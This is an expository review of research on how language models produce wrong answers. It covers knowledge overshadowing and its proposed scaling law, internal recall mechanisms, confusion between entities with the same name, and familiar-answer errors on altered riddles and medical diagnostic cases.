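The 6% figure comes from 8 hallucination labels among 131 error labels. The prompt supplied the relevant law so that the models would not have to recall it. A "hallucinated" premise therefore usually contradicted the supplied text, and the study can't show how often models misremember the law.

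Some of the errors labeled "misinterpreted" may be misapplied facts rather than simple misreadings. In one question, Marla moves from Montana to Denver for a two-year course and has no firm plans for afterwards. Many models place her legal home in Montana because the course is temporary. The correct answer is Denver, because in law a person intends to stay "indefinitely" if she has no definite plan to leave. A model that relied on the everyday sense of "indefinitely" would make much the same mistake as one that reads a basketball screen as a football play.

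Of the 70 wrong conclusions that the annotators classified, 59 followed at least one faulty premise. The other 11 came from premises that were sound but incomplete. However, answers were often correct despite faulty premises. On the full set of 175 questions, with GPT-4o as the automatic evaluator, 73.7% of GPT-4o's own traces had a correct answer, but only 44.5% had both a correct answer and no flagged error.

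### Separate scores for knowledge and inference

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores both knowledge and reasoning in each trace, so the evaluator doesn't have to label a bad step as a failure of one or the other. GPT-4o divides the trace into steps, extracts the medical claim from each, and checks it against passages from medical textbooks. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose claims agree with the textbooks.

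The score for inference, Information Gain, measures how much each step helps to predict the correct answer. It uses perplexity (PPL), a number that falls as a model assigns the answer a higher probability. If PPLᵢ is the perplexity of the correct answer after step i, the score is the average drop per step:

ΔI = [(PPL₀ − PPL₁) + (PPL₁ − PPL₂) + … + (PPLₜ₋₁ − PPLₜ)] / t

The two scores can diverge, because a false claim may still point towards the right answer and a true one may add nothing. In one trace, every medical statement is correct, but the model recommends fluorometholone without comparing it with ketotifen, which has fewer side effects. In another, the model has to identify the chemotherapy drug that damaged a patient's hearing. Its answer is carboplatin, and the trace includes the false claim that this drug works by generating free radicals.

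The best version tested answered 60.02% of the medical questions correctly and had an average Knowledge Index of 64.23. More than a third of its steps therefore failed the check, although a true claim could also fail if the search returned the wrong passage. On four of five medical benchmarks, accuracy across the versions correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index than with Information Gain. This suggests that a lack of knowledge was the main limit on these models in medicine. But all were variants of seven-billion-weight Qwen models, which probably store fewer facts than larger models.

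The comparison with mathematics is weaker because the study has no Knowledge Index for mathematics. Its claim that mathematics depends more on reasoning is based on which kind of training helped more. Rewarding correct final answers raised mathematics accuracy from 40.5% to 61.7%, while training on worked solutions raised it only to 51.9%. In medicine, training on worked solutions reportedly helped more, but the printed accuracies don't match the stated gains.

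### Why the shares differ

Some of the differences depend on the field. A mathematics problem usually contains the quantities the model needs, and most of the rules are elementary, so the model has few obscure facts to get wrong. A medical question often depends on a fact such as a drug's ingredients or a guideline's threshold, which the model must recall unless the prompt includes it.

Factual errors can be a small share of a model's failures even in medicine. In a study by Normand and colleagues, a clinician reviewed GPT-OSS-120B's output for 277 patients. The model had no reference works to consult. The team found 178 failures and classified 25 of them, or 14%, as factual. In three of the 25, the model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, implying once that it contained the blood thinner clopidogrel, once that it was a calcium channel blocker, and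 once that it was an opioid.

The 14% depends on a narrow definition. Another 30 failures came from misunderstanding how British healthcare works. For example, the model treated prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg of ramipril as an accidental duplicate, when the patient needed both to make up a 3.75 mg dose. Normand and colleagues attribute these failures to a gap in the model's base knowledge, and including them raises the share to 31%. In 49 more failures, the model applied standard guidelines without allowing for the patient, as when it advised restarting four heart drugs for a frail 80-year-old woman. Such advice may rest on a misapplied fact, and if all 49 cases did, the share would be 58%.

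Categories can also overlap. For questions that require logical inference from known facts, *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025) attributes about half of the errors to faulty inference and 42% to wrong knowledge, but between 7.9% and 21.1% involved both. Studies that allow only one label per error have to count these overlapping cases as one or the other.

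Other studies examine all traces, not only those with wrong answers. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) reports hallucinated claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and 27.5% of those from Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model. These rates include traces that contained false claims but still reached the right answer, so they can't be compared with rates measured only among wrong answers.

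Automatic judges add errors of their own. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a manual audit of 606 flagged hallucinations confirmed only 284. Another 235 were mistakes by the automatic checker, and the rest reflected differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. Most of the distinct confirmed errors were close to correct, such as a slightly wrong numerical threshold or a recommendation stated too strongly, and a lenient judge could easily have accepted many of them.

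## Why does a common fact displace the right one?

If a question rules out the physicist who formulated relativity and a model still answers "Einstein", it is answering as if that condition were missing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this pattern knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A common fact displaces a rarer one that shares part of its description, and the model combines pieces of true statements into a false one. This can happen even if the training text contains no falsehoods.

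### A question that loses a condition

Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo-7B, an open model, to name some outstanding female AI scientists. Its answer correctly included Feifei Li, but also listed Emine Saner, a journalist, and Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are male AI scientists. In naming LeCun and Bengio, the model misapplied the fact that they are AI scientists by dropping the condition "female".

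In symbols, condition A overshadows condition B when

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

The left side is the probability of an answer y when the prompt contains both conditions, and the right side is its probability when the prompt contains only A. If the two are nearly equal, B has almost no influence on the answer. The researchers also use this comparison to detect and correct the error while the model generates text.

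OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often it mentioned each combination. For AI scientists, the dominant combination had 431 mentions and the rarer one had none. A count of zero also fits a simpler explanation, that the model had learned about few women in the field, so the famous men had little to displace. This explanation works less well for male nurses. The rarer combination there had 5,124 mentions against 112,177, and the model still put a woman on its list. The model also answered Einstein when asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for relativity, although the common version had only about 1.6 times as many mentions as the negated one. So a fact can be displaced without being rare in absolute terms. But these counts are only correlational, since nobody retrained OLMo on text with different proportions.

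### Changing the proportions

To test whether imbalance causes the errors, the researchers fine-tuned other models (trained them further) on invented facts in controlled proportions. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by most of the same team, includes one such set, which asks where various events happened. The answer is "Dubai" for five unrelated events and "Istanbul" for a sixth, in which the company Majorette moves its headquarters from Paris to London. The answers are arbitrary so that the model can't rely on what it already knows. If it later answers "Dubai" to the question about Majorette, the common answer has overshadowed the rare one.

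Their measure is the relative hallucination rate:

R = HR / RR

HR is the share of rare prompts to which the model gives the common answer, and RR is the share of common prompts to which it correctly gives that answer. R is HR divided by RR, which adjusts for a model that hasn't fully learned the common answer either. For example, a model that answers "Dubai" to 45% of the Istanbul prompts and 90% of the Dubai prompts has an R of 50%.

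In the 2024 experiments, the researchers raised the ratio of common to rare statements from 10:1 to 100:1. For Llama-2-7B, R rose from 51.2% to 74.4% on questions about places and from 45.7% to 70.5% on questions about dates. Because the researchers set the ratio themselves, these increases are causal evidence that imbalance in the training text raises the error rate.

Because the answers are arbitrary, though, a model that never memorised the Istanbul pairing can't work it out, and its best guess is the answer it has seen most often. The resulting error looks the same as when the model has memorised the pairing but a stronger one suppresses it.

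### The law and its variables

In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues looked for a numerical rule. To remove the influence of real language, they trained models from scratch on statements made of randomly chosen tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Each statement has a shared part, a distinguishing part and an answer. In their readable equivalent, "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", the shared part is "Happy", the distinguishing parts are "New" and "Groundhog", and the answers are "Year" and "Day". A model that fails to use the rarer distinguishing part completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

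They varied three quantities:

- Relative popularity, P = m/n, is the number of statements with the common answer (m) divided by the number with the rare one (n). It ranged from 2 to 100.
- Relative length, L, is the number of tokens in the shared and distinguishing parts together, divided by the number in the distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the prompt and the other six words are shared, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. One model completed this sentence with Kim Jong Un, a politician. L ranged from 1 to 100.
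- Model size, S, is the number of weights. It ranged from 160 million to 13 billion.

In each experiment they changed one quantity and held the other two fixed. R rose in a straight line against the logarithm of each:

R(P) = α log(P/P₀)

R(L) = β log(L/L₀)

R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

Here α, β and γ are the slopes of the lines, and P₀, L₀ and S₀ are the values at which each line reaches zero.

As an invented example of the first formula, let α be 40 percentage points, P₀ be 1, and the logarithm be base 10. At P = 10, R is 40 × log(10) = 40%. At P = 20, it is 40 × 1.30 = 52%, and at P = 100, it is 80%. Every doubling of P adds 12 points, so going from 10 to 20 common statements per rare one raises R as much as going from 50 to 100. At P = 1,000, the formula gives 120%, which would mean the model gave the common answer more often to the wrong prompts than to the right ones. The line must therefore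 flatten at some point. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100:1.

The law consists of three separate formulas, with no rule for combining them. It can't predict, for instance, what happens when a developer doubles a model's size and also trains it on more lopsided text.

To test whether the lines carry over to ordinary sentences, the researchers used the lines fitted on random tokens to predict R for models fine-tuned on invented facts in English, about places, dates, gender, negation and simple logic. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, or about 4 percentage points if the actual rate was 50%. That is close, but the English sentences had the same structure as the random ones and came in the same controlled ratios.

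### Over-generalisation as the explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute overshadowing to over-generalisation. A model that has seen many statements with the same answer learns a general pattern, and then applies it to the exception too. They support this with a bound on how badly the model can do on new examples of the common pattern:

error on new examples ≲ error on training examples + 2μC + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

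C measures how easily this type of model could fit random noise, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The last term shrinks as m, the number of common statements, grows. The factor μ measures how sensitive the model's training error is to changes in its output, and according to the paper's derivation, it shrinks as L grows. More common statements and a longer shared part therefore both lower the bound, so the model can generalise the common pattern better.

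This derivation supports the direction of the effect but not the law itself. It bounds the error only on common statements, so the step from better generalisation to more overshadowing is an argument by analogy. The last term falls with the square root of m, not its logarithm. The researchers also treat everything except m and L as constant, so the bound does not explain the effect of model size.

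A 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's weights small and usually improves generalisation, and the hallucination rate rose.

### Do larger models lose more rare facts?

The size formula is the most surprising of the three, because larger models generally know more. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did no detectably better than older ones of the same size, which suggests that storing obscure facts requires model capacity.

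The two findings can both be true. Li counted how many facts a model gets right, while R measures how often a common answer replaces a rare one in a small artificial dataset. A larger model could know far more rare facts and still be more likely to substitute a common answer for a rare one it hasn't fully learned. Larger commercial models have usually also been trained on more text, whereas the overshadowing experiments trained models of every size on the same data.

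The evidence for the size effect is also weaker than the formula implies. The table gives R for models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on random tokens in 2024.

| Model | Weights | R at 10:1 | R at 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
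| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5% | 99.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 78.5% | 100.0% | 90.3% |

Within the Pythia family, a model more than 17 times as large averaged only 4.8 points higher, and its rate at 100:1 was slightly lower. Phi-2 averaged 6.6 points higher than the Pythia model of the same size, so the difference between families was larger than the effect of size within Pythia. The 2025 study has a similar problem. Every model above 2.8 billion weights came from a family other than Pythia, so some of the rise with size may reflect differences in design.

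R also depends on how long a model has trained. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models on the same kind of random-token data and measured R after each pass through it. In many runs, R rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. Larger models began to overshadow earlier but recovered faster, so whether the larger model looks worse depends on when training stops. Even a higher ratio of common to rare statements shortened the overshadowing, because a dataset of fixed size then contained fewer rare statements to learn.

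Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. At first, most of the loss comes from the common statements, so the model mainly learns those. Once it has mastered them, the rare statements make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and the model starts mainly learning those instead. A larger dataset with the same ratio slowed the recovery. The researchers suggest that commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens, never reach the recovery stage for many rare facts.

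On this account, overshadowing is largely unfinished learning. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 law, because Zhang and colleagues also trained their models until the loss stopped improving and still found high rates of overshadowing. Perhaps their models had not finished learning the rare statements, which were too few to noticeably affect the total loss, but neither team tested this.

### From random tokens to real facts

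Nobody can calculate P exactly for a fact about the world, because real text states the same fact in many ways and each fact competes with many others. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) used a paper's citation count as a stand-in, assuming that training text mentions highly cited papers more often. They confirmed this in two large public collections of training text. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them.

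The error rate is the number of invented and missing authors divided by the number of distinct names in the true and generated lists together. The rate was above 98% for all three models on papers with at most two citations. On the most cited papers, it was 36.4% for GPT-4o, 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.9% for Claude. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third, after controlling for field, year, title length and number of authors.

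So popularity also matters for real facts, but this study doesn't show that a common fact displaced the right one. Zhong and colleagues didn't trace the wrong names to better-known papers, and their prompt didn't let the models decline, so a model with no relevant knowledge had to make up names. An example from the 2025 law paper is closer to overshadowing. When asked who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named Yi Tay, who did write it, but also Kaplan, an author of a more famous paper on scaling laws.

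GPT-4o, at least, had stored more than it recalled. When Zhong and colleagues turned the task into a choice between four lists of authors, the model scored 79% on the least cited papers, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance when a wrong list included a real collaborator of the first author, so some of the success probably came from general clues about who works in a field.

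The evidence for an effect of length outside the laboratory is weaker. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, and it correctly answered that the cat had no chance of being alive. When they surrounded the word "dead" with a longer description of the box, it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment with a living cat. The longer prompt also resembled the original more closely, so length may not have caused the error.

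### Recall inside the network

Some researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. A signal that accompanies an answer may be only a by-product, so to show that it helps produce the answer, they have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, produces answers. They built a replacement model, an approximate copy whose features are easier to interpret, and traced which features contributed to an answer. They then tested the result on the original model.

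One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. The Dallas features also favoured Austin more directly. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it output words that weren't capitals. In both cases the answer met only the remaining condition, much as in overshadowing.

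Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, changed the model's answer to "Sacramento". The internal Texas step therefore helps produce the answer, so a wrong recall at this step can lead to a wrong answer without appearing in the text.

The timing of the steps may also matter. *Before the Word* (2026) summarises 2024 experiments by Biran and colleagues, in which models identified the intermediate item in early layers and completed the second step in late ones. When the researchers copied a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one, they corrected up to 66% of the cases the models had got wrong. In those cases the models had the information they needed, but perhaps too late for the layers that could use it.

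A different mechanism affects whether the model answers at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, since it had no record of an athlete by that name, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question, but are suppressed by features for familiar names and known answers. When the researchers strengthened the familiarity features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they weakened the known-answer features for Jordan, its output sometimes suggested uncertainty.

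A model can answer wrongly when it has learned a name but not the requested fact. In one study, a model asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the title of a famous deep-learning paper that he didn't write. The familiarity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined without any intervention. Familiarity explains why the model answered the Karpathy question, and the paper's fame probably explains why it gave that title.

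The interventions in these experiments had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

Most of the internal evidence on overshadowing itself is correlational. Huang and colleagues found that attention heads focused more on the distinguishing token as a model recovered and less as overshadowing grew worse. In their one intervention, they took a model that gave the common answer to a rare prompt and removed connections until the remaining network gave the right answer. This shows that the weights still contained enough information to answer correctly. But they chose which connections to keep by how well the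 resulting network favoured the right answer over the common one, which makes the success less surprising.

Zhong and colleagues used both correlation and intervention. In two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, they estimated a paper's citation count from the internal values just before the first word of the answer. These estimates accounted for about 60% of the variation in citation counts, compared with 13% for estimates from the title alone. When the researchers suppressed the internal direction that carried this information, the models made more errors on papers they otherwise got right. Random changes of the same size did less harm, so the direction seems to contribute to recall.

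### When two things share a name

A simple case of competing facts arises when two things share a name and only the context shows which one is meant. "Screen", for example, means one thing in basketball and another in American football. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well models separate such meanings internally. In Llama-2-7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the American state are mixed together at the input but form clearly separate groups by layer 8. Across all the ambiguous names tested, the separation score rose from 0.38 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

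These measurements are correlational, and the set-up helped the models. A language model processes text from left to right, so it processes a name at the start of a sentence before the words that explain it. Sakata and colleagues therefore gave the models each sentence twice and measured the second mention of the name. Prompts in ordinary use seldom repeat a sentence this way.

A model that separates a name's meanings well may still use the wrong one. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 names, such as Amazon, Nike and Boeing, that each refer to a company and to something else. After checking that every model could describe both meanings, they asked for a property that fits only one, such as a founding year or a date of birth. They scored whether the model chose the right meaning, not whether its answer was accurate.

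The models chose the correct meaning for 85.4% of the names when the question concerned their preferred meaning, and for 74.5% when it concerned the other. Naming the type, as in "company Apple", raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%. When asked for Boeing's date of birth, no model took the name to mean the founder, although the company was only about 1.5 times as popular on Wikipedia. With Tesla and Disney, where the person is more popular than the company, models tended to give a person's date of birth. This fits the popularity effect, but here too popularity is only correlated with the choice. Larger models did better, contrary to the overshadowing law. The smallest model chose the right meaning 77.6% of the time, while Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did so about 90% of the time.

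Confusion between two people with the same name is harder to measure. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other subjects, with a short description of each to prevent mix-ups. The headline score counts biographies of the wrong person, refusals and vague answers together as failures. In earlier work, Li found that citations explain only about a third of whether a model recognises a researcher, and that a distinctive name is one of the other factors. For the 1,400 factual questions, he excluded researchers whose names were likely to belong to several people. This made the test of stored knowledge cleaner but removed the cases in which a model would most often recall a true fact about the wrong person.

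## Why do models give the familiar answer to a changed question?

A model can recall a whole solution in place of the one a question needs, just as it can recall a common fact in place of a rarer one. If someone changes a few words of a famous riddle so that its trick disappears, a model may still give the famous answer. That answer is correct for the original riddle, so the model has misapplied a true fact. Models can make a similar mistake when a prompt changes a rule or convention, as with the swapped Python functions.

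Psychologists use the terms "mental set" and "Einstellung effect" for this habit of applying a familiar solution to a problem that no longer calls for it.

### Mental set in people

The classic demonstration is a set of water-jar problems that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942. People had to measure out an exact amount of water using three jars of fixed sizes. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the smallest jar twice:

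127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several problems with this solution, people got one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 is much shorter. Many people who had practised the long method didn't notice the short one. In another problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, but the short one works (28 − 3 = 25). Some people who had practised failed to solve this problem.

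Luchins created the habit during the experiment. In 1998, Jennifer Wiley showed that accurate knowledge gained over years can have the same effect. Her participants had to find one word that goes with three others, such as "plate", "broken" and "shot". The answer is "glass". Someone who knows baseball well may think of "home plate", and "home" also goes with "broken", but not with "shot". On puzzles like this, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little. Language models are more like Wiley's baseball experts than Luchins's participants, because their habits come mostly from training and not from the problems they have just solved.

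Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tested three models from 2024 with a design closer to Luchins's. The models filled in sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the repeated 7 allows a shortcut. In one condition, sums without a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, came first. This did not change the number of steps the models took. Models that wrote out their reasoning used three steps in every condition. The researchers interpret this as a mental set, but a general tendency to write out every step would produce the same result.

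The accuracy scores are also unreliable because the printed answer key is wrong for three of the twelve sums. With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored four out of six on the shortcut sums and five out of six on the others. A model that solved all twelve correctly would get the same scores under this key.

### Red herrings in a quiz show

An earlier study resembles Wiley's more closely. In the British quiz show *Only Connect*, contestants sort 16 words into four groups of four, and the writers plant red herrings, words that seem to belong together but don't. One puzzle includes Churchill, Marx and Castro, who seem to form a group of historical figures. But Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst, all gay neighbourhoods.

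Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, gave 494 of these puzzles to GPT-4. It solved at most seven, while the show's contestants had solved 285. The researchers then randomly swapped groups between puzzles, which kept each group intact but broke up most of the planted distractions. GPT-4's best result rose to 68.

The red herrings therefore did hurt GPT-4's performance, but it still failed 86% of the puzzles when most of the red herrings were absent. Many groups also required obscure British knowledge, such as the names of professional snooker players. The result is mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is far weaker than current models and the researchers didn't ask it to reason step by step.

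### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (June 2026) ran the most direct test of whether models give the familiar answer to a changed question. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and wrote an altered version of each, with similar wording but no trick.

In one of the original questions, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the reader has to explain how. The intended answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is the day after Sunday. The word that changes the answer, "Monday", is in the question, whereas the question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash depends on an unstated fact.

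Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, for a total of 5,400 responses. The researchers asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. They report that no model ran in thinking mode, in which a model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Another model marked the responses and agreed closely with a human marker on a sample of 240. In a parallel experiment, 100 adults each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

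The models gave acceptable answers to 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%). The table gives each model's results and the share of the originals it could reproduce almost word for word in a separate memory test.

| Model | Originals reproduced | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered riddles |
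|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the original riddles and lowest on the altered ones, far below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick or some other non-literal reading.

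Gemini 3.1 Pro was the clear exception. It looked for a trick in about 3% of its responses, while each of the other eight models did so in more than a third. Those eight averaged about 46% on the altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues don't explain the difference. Hidden reasoning is one possible explanation, because they explicitly switched thinking off only for Qwen and left the other models on their default settings. On *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of simple questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged more than 1,000 reasoning tokens per question even at its low setting (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). If it also used hidden reasoning on the riddles, its score isn't comparable with those of models that answered immediately.

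The scoring makes little difference to the overall pattern. The researchers had planned to accept only the intended answer to each riddle, but found that some altered riddles still allow the familiar answer. For example, the cowboy's horse could still be named Sunday and leave on a Monday. The figures above count such answers as correct. Under the stricter scoring, people's accuracy on the originals fell to 36.7%, and the models' accuracy still dropped sharply from the originals to the altered riddles.

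The comparison with people is less straightforward because the researchers excluded responses from participants who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants solved only about half of the originals, so most of them probably had no famous answer to repeat, whereas the models had memorised many of the originals. The experiment therefore can't show that people who know a riddle well would notice the change, and Wiley's results with baseball experts suggest that some of them wouldn't.

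### What remembering a riddle does

For the memory test, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words in an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real text, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim. All nine models could complete a well-known riddle about an echo, but there were others that no model could complete.

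They then compared these scores with accuracy, after allowing for general differences between models and between riddles. They report the results as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high.

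Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each version. If its recall were one standard deviation better, its chance would rise to 59% on the original (1.43 / 2.43) and fall to 43% on the altered version (0.76 / 1.76).

Better recall of a riddle went with higher accuracy on the original version but lower accuracy on the changed version, where the remembered answer no longer applied. If the well-remembered riddles were merely easier to understand, good recall should go with higher accuracy on both. The effect is fairly small, and it is a correlation, since nobody trained a model with and without a particular riddle.

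Memory also can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the original riddles, yet one solved 34.6% of the altered riddles and the other 86.0%. A model can evidently remember a riddle without giving the original answer to an altered version. The two models may differ in whether they check the remembered answer against the altered wording, but the experiment didn't test this.

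### Is the model correcting a typing error?

Some of these answers may not be mistakes. The altered cowboy riddle differs from the original by a single word, so the user may have meant to ask the famous one, and people often respond to what a speaker meant rather than what they said. The altered version also still asks how this is possible, which is an odd question about a man who stays one night and leaves the next day.

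Whether this guess is reasonable depends on how often people send each version on purpose. Suppose users try to ask the original riddle 10,000 times and write "Monday" by mistake in one of every 500 attempts. The model would then receive 20 accidental copies of the altered riddle. If five more users asked the altered version deliberately, 20 of the 25 people who sent it would want the famous answer.

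Fascendini and colleagues discuss a related objection, that looking for a trick could be sound statistical inference because nearly all riddle-like questions in the training text have one. They reply that, whatever one calls it, the models don't check whether the question they were given needs a trick. That fairly describes most of the models, but it doesn't settle whether they guessed badly about what the user meant. The memory test doesn't settle this either, because a model can treat the change as a typing error only if it remembers the original. Under both explanations, models should give the familiar answer more often to riddles they remember better.

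Some of the changes are too large for anyone to make by mistyping, which is stronger evidence against the typing-error explanation. One original asks what has branches but no fruit, trunk or leaves, and a bank is an acceptable answer. The altered version asks what has branches, fruit, a trunk and leaves. In another original, the safest of three doors is the one with a lion that hasn't eaten for three years, because the lion must be dead. In the altered version, the lion hasn't eaten for three days, and an empty room replaces a burning one. The study doesn't give separate scores for small and large changes, which would help to test the explanation.

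A model that treated the changed wording as a possible typing error could also answer the question as written and mention the famous version, but the prompt discouraged this by requiring one definitive answer. Researchers could test the typing-error explanation by telling the models that the wording is deliberate and counting how many of the errors disappear. Without that test, the explanation is plausible for the cowboy question but weak for the questions about the doors and the branches.

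### The familiar diagnosis

The typing-error explanation is harder to defend in medicine, where someone who describes an unusual patient normally wants advice about that patient. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions that suggest a familiar answer but contain a detail that rules it out.

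In one example, a patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible, but the patient takes a blood thinner, which would normally suggest one. GPT-4o still raised the possibility of a bleed and pointed to the patient's abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), even though an abnormal EEG would be expected in a patient without a brain.

Another question involves an amputated limb and a doubtful blood pressure reading. The usual response to a doubtful reading is to take it again. OpenAI's o1 recommended this and claimed that specialised cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. No such cuffs exist, but DeepSeek-R1 made the same false claim in its reasoning trace. The models may have recalled the false fact first, or they may have settled on the familiar routine and then produced a claim that made it seem possible.

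The best models in the study were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and o1 with 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. The researchers kept a question only if at least two of three physicians considered it reasonable for a new medical graduate. Obscure knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain most of the errors, but the researchers didn't test separately whether the models knew the relevant facts.

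The questions were hard for people too. For 20 of the 100 questions, most of the five physicians gave the wrong answer, and DeepSeek-R1 answered nine of those 20 correctly in at least 11 of 15 attempts. A bigger weakness is that the questions have no ordinary versions, so if a model fails the one about the patient without a brain, nobody can tell whether it would have answered correctly about a typical patient on the same drug. The models tested are also old, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones on the same questions.

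*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing comparison, using somewhat newer models and a different set of cases. Its benchmark contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. These resemble minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single fact that changes the correct answer. In each pair, the second description replaces whichever findings distinguished the original disease from its closest alternative, so that the alternative becomes the correct diagnosis. The rest stays largely the same. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% valid.

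The main measure is the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = pairs with the original diagnosis given both times / pairs with the original case diagnosed correctly

The measure counts only pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly, because repeating a wrong diagnosis wouldn't show that the model had stuck with a correct one. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. For the altered case, it repeated the original diagnosis in 51.9% of those pairs, gave the correct new diagnosis in 29%, and named a third disease in the remaining 19%. The bias trap rate was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

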